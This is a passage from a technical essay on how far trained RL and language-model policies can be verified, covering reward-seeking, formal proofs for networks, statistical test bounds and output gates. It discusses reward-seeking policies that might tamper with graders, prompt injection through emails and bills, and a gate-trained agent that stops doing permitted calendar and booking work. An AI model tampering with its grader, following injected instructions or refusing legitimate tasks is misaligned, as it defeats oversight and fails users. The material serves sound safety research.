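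Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, objects to describing reward as an objective at all. The essay is mainly about policy-gradient training, the kind used in RLVR, and describes reward as a signal that strengthens the network computations that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. Even if the robot later learns how the button works, it has never been rewarded for trying to press it. Turner therefore expects trained systems not to make reward their main goal.

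Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in training, a policy that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Convergence theorems don't settle whether real systems will seek reward, because these systems do not try every action.

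Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. A system that understands its situation well could choose whichever actions it expects to be rewarded. Christiano expects this strategy to get more reward than trying to do the task, so training should favour it over time, unless the reward agrees perfectly with success at the task. Christiano considers that an extremely strong condition.

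A verified reward whose specification captures the intent comes close to meeting that condition. If the policy also can't tamper with the grader during training, a policy that seeks reward earns the same score as one that does the task for its own sake. The verified reward then removes the advantage that Christiano describes, but it doesn't favour the second policy over the first. The two would behave differently only in use, for example if the system gained access to the grader's files.

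Turner also acknowledged not having analysed language models that go through reinforcement learning after learning from a large body of text. This omission matters more now, because such models have already been trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning about how to score well may therefore be present from the start, and training could strengthen it. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, training on honest programs seems to have strengthened reasoning about tests. Turner, who supervised that work, thinks it supports the view that reward strengthens the computations that produced an output. One commenter replied that an update favours whichever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that this change may not strengthen the computation that produced the text.

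The two accounts agree more than their different terms suggest. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, commented that the paper's argument about deception already depends on training strengthening existing computations. Turner answered that calling the reward an objective still gives people the wrong expectations. His practical advice also differs from the paper's. He recommends that researchers stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and study which computations a training process strengthens.

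The CoinRun agent could contain a search process whose objective is to get as far right as possible, or it could be a collection of habits that each produce movement to the right. The mismatch between the policy and the critic is a reason to doubt that the whole system has a single objective, but it doesn't rule out search within the policy. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. More scores from the original levels could not distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict a perfect run to the coin. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations or find new situations in which the descriptions predict different behaviour.

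## What can be proved about a trained policy?

After training, the policy is a fixed program with known weights, so engineers can analyse it mathematically. A proof about its behaviour can therefore start from the finished network and ignore the reward and training that produced it. The proof needs its own specification of acceptable behaviour, and it no longer applies once further training changes the weights.

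### Checking one decision

The simplest proofs concern a single decision. Marzari and colleagues illustrate them with a robot that receives distance readings from a laser scanner and the direction of its goal. A network turns these numbers into three scores, for going forward, left and right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. It must not go forward if there is an obstacle straight ahead. Because sensors are noisy, the designers take the typical readings for this situation and define a region $X$ of inputs by letting each number vary by up to a fixed amount. Let $Y$ be the set of outputs in which "forward" has the highest score, which are unsafe here. The policy $f$ passes if no $x$ in $X$ gives an output $f(x)$ in $Y$.

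A solver can search for an input in $X$ whose output lies in $Y$. If it finds one, the engineer has a concrete failure to study. If it exhausts the possibilities, the policy is safe on $X$. Alternatively, a program can push the whole region through the network layer by layer and calculate a set $R$ that contains every output the network can produce on $X$. To keep the calculation fast, $R$ is usually larger than the true set of outputs. There are three possible results:

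- If $R$ and $Y$ have no point in common, the policy is safe on every input in $X$.
- If $R$ lies entirely inside $Y$, the policy chooses the unsafe action on every input in $X$.
- If $R$ lies partly inside $Y$, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the unsafe points in $R$.

A small example shows how an inconclusive check can become a proof. Suppose the sensor error $e$ lies between −1 and 1, and forward's lead over the better turn is

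$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-e)-1.5.$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The first two terms can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, but they are never positive together. A program that bounds them separately can only show that the lead is at most 0.5, which doesn't rule out unsafe behaviour. If the program splits the region at $e=0$, one term is 0 in each half, so the lead is at most −0.5, which proves that the robot turns. Verifiers automate this splitting, though in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

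Some newer methods map all the inputs in a region on which the policy fails, so that engineers can retrain the policy on those inputs or keep it away from them. Exact maps can be slow to compute. On one collision-avoidance benchmark in the survey, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

### Why exact checks are hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then

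$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, and $1-a$ expresses "not $a$". If a network computes $m$ such conditions and adds the results, its output can reach $m$ only if some assignment makes all the conditions true at once. A verifier that always decided quickly whether an output of $m$ is possible would also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and no known algorithm does that.

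The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once we fix which of them receive positive inputs, the network is linear and standard methods settle the question easily. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ such patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues' algorithm postpones choosing a pattern by letting a candidate solution temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one by one and splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. In practice, it can ignore many of the ReLUs.

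Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had calculated a large table of advice by dynamic programming, which finds a best policy for a known model, and then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 ReLUs and chooses among five pieces of advice: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. The proof covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, nearly straight ahead and approaching, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

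### A safe decision can still end in a collision

Two aircraft may still collide after a network advises a turn, because the turn may come too late or the network may reverse its advice a few seconds later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They defined a collision as two aircraft at the same height being less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and asked whether aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet apart could collide.

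They divided all collision states into 1,267,200 small cells and worked backwards from each, calculating exactly where the aircraft could have been one second before. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, and repeated the step until no earlier positions remained or they reached a permitted starting point. They rounded positions, speeds and angles before running the networks, so that the number of network inputs was finite. Whenever the rounded system had a collision, they replayed the flight with the original networks.

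The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, the intruder approaches from behind and the drone is already moving clear of its path, but the system turns the drone back into that path. This happened even with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision under these ideal conditions is a definite fault, but a proof of safety under them would not cover an intruder that turns.

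Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers the system with rounded inputs, with collisions checked once a second. Engineers could make it apply to the deployed system by installing the rounding step on the aircraft, though the advice would be slightly coarser. The proof doesn't extend far below this speed range, since the original networks cause a collision at 964 feet per second.

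### What each method must know about the environment

Proofs about whole runs require a model of how the environment responds to actions, and methods differ in how much that model must specify.

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Single-decision check | Every input in a region leads to an allowed action | Which inputs matter, but not how the environment responds |
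| Closed-loop reachability | No run from the stated starting points enters an unsafe state, usually within a fixed time | The equations of motion, or reliable bounds on them |
| Barrier certificate | Runs never enter an unsafe state, however long they last | The effect of each step throughout the region the certificate covers |
| Lyapunov certificate | Runs settle at a target | The same |
| Model checking | The exact probability that a run meets a specification | Every state and every transition probability |

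Bak and Tran's analysis is a form of closed-loop reachability. Most such methods work forwards and calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If every step made the set another 5% too wide, it would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps and would probably overlap an unsafe region the system never enters.

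A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that can prove safety without following the run step by step. It is at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If every step from a state with $B\ge0$ leads to a state with $B\ge0$, no run can reach an unsafe state.

For example, suppose a robot at distance $d$ metres from a wall always moves forward by $(d-1)/2$, and it must never come closer than one metre. Let $B(d)=d-1$, its distance from the one-metre mark. After one step the new distance from the wall is $(d+1)/2$, so $B$ has halved and is still at least 0. The robot therefore never comes too close, even in an endless run. $B$ is also a Lyapunov certificate, a quantity that keeps falling towards zero as the system approaches its target, so the robot settles at the one-metre mark. But if the floor is slippery and the robot can slide an extra ten centimetres,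 the step calculation is wrong and both proofs fail.

Such a simple formula rarely exists for complex systems, so researchers often train a second network to act as the certificate. They then have to prove that this network has the required properties throughout the region, which brings back the difficulties of network verification. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it. (Engineers can also use a certificate while the system runs, to block unsafe actions.)

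Model checking, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain it, explores all possible executions of a discrete model, and either confirms that they meet the specification or produces one that doesn't. They contrast it with falsification, which only looks for failures and proves nothing if it finds none. With a fixed policy and known transition probabilities, a model checker can also calculate probabilities. Suppose that at each step a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.3, falls into a hole with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is. Its chance $p$ of ever reaching the goal satisfies

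$$p=0.3+0.6\,p,$$

so $p=0.75$. If the true chance of falling is 0.2, the answer drops to 0.6, so a small error in the model can matter a lot.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, used the model checker PRISM to calculate the exact probability that each policy they trained would meet its temporal-logic specification. Earlier researchers had judged such policies by their rewards or estimated values. One task was to keep returning to either of two camps on an 8 × 8 frozen lake without ever falling into a hole, although the learner slips sideways in two thirds of its moves. On another task, the PRISM results showed that training missed the best policy when the discount factor was 0.9 instead of 0.99. The learner trained without the transition probabilities, but PRISM needed all of them. Providing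 them is feasible for a small grid but seldom for a real robot.

### What clean test runs can establish

Engineers without a usable model of the environment can still run the policy many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability $p$ on inputs from a distribution $Q$, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

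$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. For 3,000 trials the bound is 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million trials. The 95% confidence means that a policy with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied this reasoning to a robot that must turn aside in a prescribed way when an obstacle approaches. They first tested a hand-written controller with small random changes to its commands. Then they trained a policy to choose changes within the same range so that the robot would reach its goal faster. The first test did not cover the trained policy, which doesn't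 choose at random, so they tested it separately. It met the specification in all 50 simulated runs, which supports a success rate of at least 95% with confidence $1-0.95^{50}\approx92.3\%$. Reaching 95% confidence would have taken 59 runs.

The bound applies only to the tested policy and to inputs drawn from $Q$. Suppose that only one prompt in 100,000 from $Q$ requires carrying. The addition policy that drops every carry then passes 3,000 random tests with probability 97%, and the resulting bound of 0.1% is correct for prompts from $Q$. But the policy gets about 83% of sums wrong when all digits are equally likely. The bound also does not cover inputs chosen by an opponent, such as the programs that searched for KataGo's weaknesses.

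Selecting a policy by its test results also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each fail 0.1% of the time, and tests each one 3,000 times. Each policy has about a 5% chance of finishing its test with no failures, but the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If the team deploys that policy and reports only its test, the stated confidence is too high. The team needs to run a fresh test after choosing, or use a stricter bound that accounts for the number of policies tested. The checker that counts failures must also be sound, because any failure it misses is counted as a success.

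Even very large tests can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the two aircraft approached the same height, in batches of 1.5 million, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, or roughly one in 21 million encounters. A single batch would have had about a 93% chance of showing no collisions, which would have supported a correct upper bound of two collisions per million encounters. The colliding drones in these simulations flew at no more than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. An airline regulator might accept a collision rate of one in 21 million, but might not accept the same fault if a hostile pilot could trigger it deliberately.

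### Certifying the updates

Statistical bounds can also apply to the training process. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to limit the damage from an imperfect verifier. Each verdict from the verifier leads to a proposed update that would make a response more or less likely. A rule then accepts the update, discards it, or consults a second verifier, which is available only a limited number of times. An accepted update is called harmful if the correct verdict would have changed the response's likelihood in the opposite direction.

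To choose the rule, Hu and colleagues fix a list of candidates in advance, run them on a separate set of examples, and record every decision before they reveal the correct labels. Let $b_t$ be 1 if a candidate accepts update $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_t$ be 1 if the accepted update is harmful. To certify that at most a share $\rho$ of accepted updates are harmful, a candidate must satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(h_t-\rho\,b_t)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(3K/\delta)}{2n}}\;\le\;0,$$

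where $n$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. The square root allows for bad luck in the sample. If no candidate qualifies, the system discards all updates.

With a target of 8%, the method trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training. It accepted 41% of the updates, and 7.0% of those were harmful. At these rates, the square-root term must be small for the bound to meet the target. If the certification examples had the same rates, a certificate at 95% confidence would need about 113,000 correctly labelled examples, even with a single candidate rule.

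The certificate is valid only for the policy and verifier that produced the examples. When the policy's outputs or the verifier change, Hu and colleagues start a new stage and certify again on fresh examples. When they reused a GSM8K certificate on SVAMP, another set of word problems, the harmful share rose to 10.7%, above the target. Recalibrating on SVAMP brought it down to 7.4%.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would not prove what the finished policy does. With the exact addition checker, no update is harmful, yet training can produce a policy that drops every carry. Hu and colleagues therefore say that the final model's safety requires a separate evaluation.

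### Testing an agent with a few questions

A few answers can replace thousands of trials if they determine all of an agent's behaviour. Brown and colleagues compare their approach, value alignment verification, to a driving test. They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for its own reward. They also assume that this reward and the human's are both weighted sums of the same known features of each state, such as the colour of a grid square. The robot's weights $w'$ then determine which policies it might follow.

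For each action $a$ in state $s$, let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the discounted total of each feature that the human's preferred policy would collect after taking that action. The robot passes if

$$w'\cdot\bigl(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\bigr)>0$$

for every state, every action $a$ that is optimal for the human and every action $b$ that is not. Brown and colleagues prove that any rational robot that passes is exactly aligned in that environment. The inequality has to be strict because a robot whose weights are all zero is indifferent between actions and might do anything.

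Most of the inequalities are redundant, so the test can be short. In one gridworld, the human gives 50 points for a green goal square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue water square. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot: whether it prefers going to the goal over crossing more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to blue ones. If the tester can design the environments and see the robot's complete policy in each, two environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward.

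Watching a policy's actions doesn't give the same certainty. A policy may choose at random, so it can act correctly in a state once and wrongly in the same state later. People also have trouble stating their rewards exactly. In a driving simulation where a program with a known reward stood in for the human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, the test was 72% accurate.

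The rationality assumption is hard to justify for trained networks. Policy-gradient training doesn't give the policy a stored reward function that a tester could query, and the CoinRun agent's policy and critic did not seem to share an objective. A language model will answer questions about its preferences, but those answers are also outputs, and Brown and colleagues' theorem doesn't connect them to what the model does during a task.

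### Proofs for language models

Large language models are far too large for these exact methods. Their transformer design adds another obstacle because attention, which combines information from different parts of a text, is not made of straight-line pieces as a ReLU network is. Marzari and colleagues describe verifying transformer policies as an open problem. For models that act as agents, the environment also includes people, websites and other software, so nobody knows its transition probabilities.

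Researchers have proved accuracy bounds for very small transformers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 parameters, so a model with a billion parameters is roughly 120,000 times larger. A computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, but the computation this requires grows exponentially with the length of the input.

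To find proofs that need less computation, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. Attention goes mostly to the largest number, because each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, and each network then copies the number that gets the most attention. With this explanation, they could check the parts of a network separately instead of running it on every combination of inputs.

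| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check three parts of the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees from the shorter proofs are much weaker because the explanation of the network is incomplete. The network also contains small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these worst cases as the main obstacle, and the build-up would presumably grow with the number of layers.

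The theorems also concern average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% allows almost 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't show which inputs they are. The approach could in principle cover any property with a formal specification, but requirements such as honesty don't have one.

Engineers can still prove claims about a larger model on a limited set of prompts by running all of them. For example, there are a million ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros. An engineer can put each pair into the same fixed sentence, run the model on it and apply the exact checker to the response. At 1,000 prompts a second, this takes about 17 minutes. If every response passes, and the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, this proves the policy claim for those million prompts. The proof doesn't cover the same questions worded differently, and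 checking every pair of ten-digit numbers this way would take about three billion years.

The probability of a rare output is easier to measure when the specification gives the output's exact text. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a program can read off that the forbidden answer "yes" has a probability of one in a billion after a given prompt. Showing by sampling that the probability is this low would take about three billion responses without a "yes". But a behaviour such as giving dangerous advice covers far too many texts for a program to add up their probabilities.

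Reading off probabilities also reveals a failure only if the right prompt is tested. Suppose one prompt in a million always produces the forbidden answer and the others never do. The average failure rate is one in a million, the same as if every prompt carried a one-in-a-million risk. In a random sample of 3,000 prompts, the program would detect the uniform risk at the first prompt but miss the single bad prompt 99.7% of the time.

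## Does checking every output in use close the gap?

An engineer who cannot prove anything about a large policy can still check each output before releasing it. The system draws a response $y$ from the trained policy $\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)$, runs a verifier $V$ on it, and releases it if $V(x,y)=1$ and releases nothing otherwise. If the verifier is sound, every released response meets the specification. This guarantee does not depend on $\hat\pi$, so it holds even if training stopped early, the policy learned the wrong goal, or the prompt is unlike any in training.

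The addition policy that drops every carry gets about 83% of sums wrong when all digits are equally likely. If the exact checker screens its answers, users get a correct answer about 17% of the time and no answer otherwise. A shift in the prompts changes how often they get an answer, but it can't make a released answer wrong. The policy is redundant here, since the checker has to work out the sum anyway and could print it. Screening is useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, one multiplication confirms two proposed factors of a 300-digit number, however hard they were to find.

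### Trying until something passes

A rejected response costs only computing time, so the system can try again. If each try succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, ten tries include a correct response with probability

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97.$$

With a sound and complete verifier, the user gets a correct answer 97% of the time and no answer the other 3%. Kleppmann (2025) likewise argues in *Prediction* that a language model can write nonsense without doing harm when its proofs are machine-checked, because the proof checker rejects the nonsense and the model has to try again.

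The 97% depends on the policy having a 30% chance on every problem. If it always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, its average success rate is still 30%, but ten tries produce an answer for only 30% of problems.

Retrying is riskier when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts each wrong answer with probability 1%, and the policy cannot solve the problem at all. After 100 independent wrong tries, the chance that at least one has passed is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. More generally, let $p$ be the probability that a try is right and $f$ the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts every right answer and the system releases the first answer that passes, the share of released answers that are wrong is

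$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The table uses $f=1\%$.

| Success per try | Chance of releasing an answer within 100 tries | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | almost 100% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 91% |
| 0% | 63% | 100% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but on the hardest problems most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Allowing fewer tries reduces the number of released answers without changing the share that are wrong. A second verifier with an independent 1% error rate would cut the 63% to about 1%. But two verifiers often share mistakes, for example if the same person wrote both and misunderstood the task.

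The tries may not be independent either. If the policy gives the same wrong answer 100 times, a deterministic verifier returns the same verdict each time, so the risk stays at 1%. But if training used the same verifier, the policy may have learned to produce the errors that the verifier accepts, so $f$ can be much higher than the measured rate.

### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians recently relied on output checking for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second.

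The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They gave four grounds:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
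3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

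None of the four grounds concerns Claude's training. Had Anthropic trained Claude on a faulty reward, the checks would establish just as much.

Other mathematicians published the details of their checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that the desired theorem was added as an axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers and found no errors. Both used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to run the checks, so it helps that many other people compiled the code too. Rubinstein has completed the check but is still writing a guide to the argument for human readers. The 265-page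 draft of 22 November still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

The statement needs as much care as the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. In this version, $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers when $n\ge3$, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version because it is false. A misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

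Real projects have such mismatches. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and according to Xena, in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume so. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem with a machine-checked proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

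Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a proof checker, though he mentions in the same post that Lean has had at least one soundness bug. That is a good reason to run several independently written checkers on an important proof. Extra checkers don't protect against a wrong theorem statement, because they all check the proof against the same statement.

### One check for many later runs

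When a proof is about a computer program, checking the proof once can cover every later run. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's project with the company Theorem, in which Claude wrote formal proofs that 123 open-source libraries, in compiled form, have certain security properties. The project also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years.

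The theorems cover 239 small test programs built on these libraries. Engineers usually use such programs for fuzzing, which means feeding software many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing tries only a sample of inputs. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports proofs that, for every input up to 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

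An image library that decodes every picture in the wrong colours could still satisfy this theorem. The proofs also assume a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they don't cover a machine that behaves differently from the model. Within those limits, the guarantee is much stronger than anything engineers can currently prove about Claude itself, which is far too large to verify but can write proofs about programs that are small enough.

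### The same gate in training and in use

Yu's *Policy-Verified Self-Training* compares two uses of an exact rule checker on the same agent. The checker scores the agent's tool calls in training, and it can also act as a gate in use, refusing forbidden calls. The agents work on banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker tries to misdirect them by hiding instructions in text they read, such as an email or a bill. This attack is called prompt injection. The gate records where each piece of text came from and never counts text from a bill or an email as the user's own words. For example, it refuses a payment if the user never named the recipient and the recipient isn't in the account history.

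Yu trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in two stages. The model first made 2,351 attempts at the training tasks, with and without attacks. In the first stage, it learned to imitate 158 attempts that had completed the task without a forbidden call. The second stage used 113 pairs of attempts at the same task. One attempt in each pair was successful and compliant, and the other ended just after a call that the gate would refuse. Training made the first kind of attempt more likely relative to the second. (This is preference training on stored attempts, not the usual RLVR procedure of sampling fresh responses for every update.)

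The control experiments used the same first stage and the same good examples but chose the bad examples differently. The table shows results on user tasks that Yu held out from training, measured under attack and with the gate switched off.

| Training | Bad examples that broke a rule | Runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
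| First stage only | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Both stages, bad examples chosen by the gate | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Both stages, any failed attempt | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Both stages, attempts where the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Both stages, failed attempts that broke no rule | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |

The trained agent broke fewer rules when a larger share of the bad examples broke a rule. This is good evidence that the agent learned from the gate's verdicts and not just from preference training in general. Most rows average three training runs, but the row for successful attacks comes from a single run.

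The gate also measures the outcome, so the number of forbidden calls it records could have fallen because the agent learned violations that the gate misses. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because successful attacks also fell, and the benchmark measures those separately, using a measure that played no part in the gate-based training. However, Yu wrote some of the security rules with these attacks in mind.

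The trained agent still attempted a forbidden call in about one run in ten. The next table shows the results with the gate switched on. Its figures come from a single training run, so the trained agent's rate without the gate differs slightly from the average above.

| Agent | Gate | Runs with an attempted forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Off | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
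| Untrained | On | 39.2% | 0.0% | 32.2% |
| Trained on the gate's verdicts | Off | 9.2% | 0.4% | 40.0% |
| Trained on the gate's verdicts | On | 8.8% | 0.0% | 36.0% |

If the gate works correctly and every call goes through it, neither agent can carry out a call the rules forbid. Training reduced the share of runs in which the gate intervened from 39.2% to 8.8%, and the trained agent completed more tasks behind the gate than the untrained one.

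The zeros for successful attacks are weaker evidence. Even if the roughly 240 runs were independent, seeing no successes would support only an upper bound of about 1.2% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. An attack can also succeed without breaking a compiled rule. When Yu put the gate in front of the agent from the last control experiment, one attack got through by adding an event to a calendar. The rule for calendar events checked only that the user had asked for some change, not that the user had asked for this event.

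### Does the training carry over?

The agent also resisted an attack worded differently from the one in training. The share of runs with forbidden calls fell from 37.7% to 11.0%, almost the same improvement as before. In a harder test that left the office tasks and their rules out of training, the share fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, compared with 14.1% when training included them.

That improvement came mainly from tools used in both the office and travel tasks. The share of runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, but the share with a forbidden file deletion, which is possible only in the office tasks, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. A policy trained on an exact check can therefore get worse at a rule that its training did not cover. Once an engineer loads the office rules, the gate enforces them from the first call, whether or not the policy's training carries over from the travel tasks.

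### The cost of refusing

A gate that refuses legitimate actions makes the agent less useful. This is clearest in the travel tasks, where two held-out tasks require the agent to create a calendar event. Each appears with seven attacks, for 14 runs. The untrained agent completed nine of these runs without the gate and three with it. In one task, the user asks the agent to "add an event". The rule checks for one of twelve request words, such as "schedule" or "change", and "add" is not among them.

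Other refusals are harder to fix. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The gate refuses because the user never named the recipient. An attacker could put a false account number in the same place, so a rule that allowed this payment might allow the attack too.

After training, the agent completed none of the 14 runs even with the gate switched off, because it had stopped creating calendar events. Its success rate across all travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. The training attempts had included 25 legitimate calendar events, but these weren't enough to teach it which events were allowed. Limiting how many bad examples involved each tool raised the overall success rate to 43.9% but didn't improve the rate on travel tasks.

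Avoidance explains only part of the improvement. Yu took 41 situations from the training tasks and gave the agent a permitted and a forbidden version of each. The untrained agent carried out 56.1% of the forbidden actions and 19.5% of the permitted ones. After training, it carried out none of the forbidden actions and 24.4% of the permitted ones. All the permitted actions that the trained agent carried out were payments or emails, so it had learned to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of those tools.

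Similar training on an airline benchmark produced an agent that made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations. It broke no rules but still scored 31.7%, because some of the tasks require no change. A gate doesn't distinguish a careful agent from an idle one, so someone also has to measure how much work the agent does. Yu also recommends running the untrained agent's attempts through the gate before training, to look for refusals of actions the user asked for.

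### Checks that need the answer

Many of the verifiers used in training cannot check outputs in use because they need a reference answer, which a user with a new question doesn't have. The airline benchmark has the same limitation, since it measures success by comparing the final state of the database with an expected state, which nobody has prepared in real use.

Yu's training therefore used both the gate's verdict and the benchmark's record of whether the agent had completed the task. Only the gate is available after deployment, and it guarantees that the agent will not do certain forbidden things, but not that it will do the task correctly.

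Users can sometimes ask for an output that a program can check without a reference answer. For a mathematical question, they can ask for a Lean proof instead of just an answer, if someone writes the formal statement. Programmers can write tests or a contract for the program they want. This moves the work of writing a specification from the training team to the user, and many requests have no usable specification. For example, no existing program can establish that a summary of a legal contract is fair.

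### Safe steps that add up to harm

A gate that checks each action separately can miss harm from a sequence of actions. Suppose a bank's gate blocks transfers above £1,000. An agent can still move £9,000 in ten transfers of £900. The designers can fix this gap by having the gate keep a running total, but they have to anticipate the problem. Similarly, if the gate allows an agent to read a confidential file and to send ordinary emails, the agent could email the file's contents.

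For robots and vehicles, checking the next step may be too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=40$$

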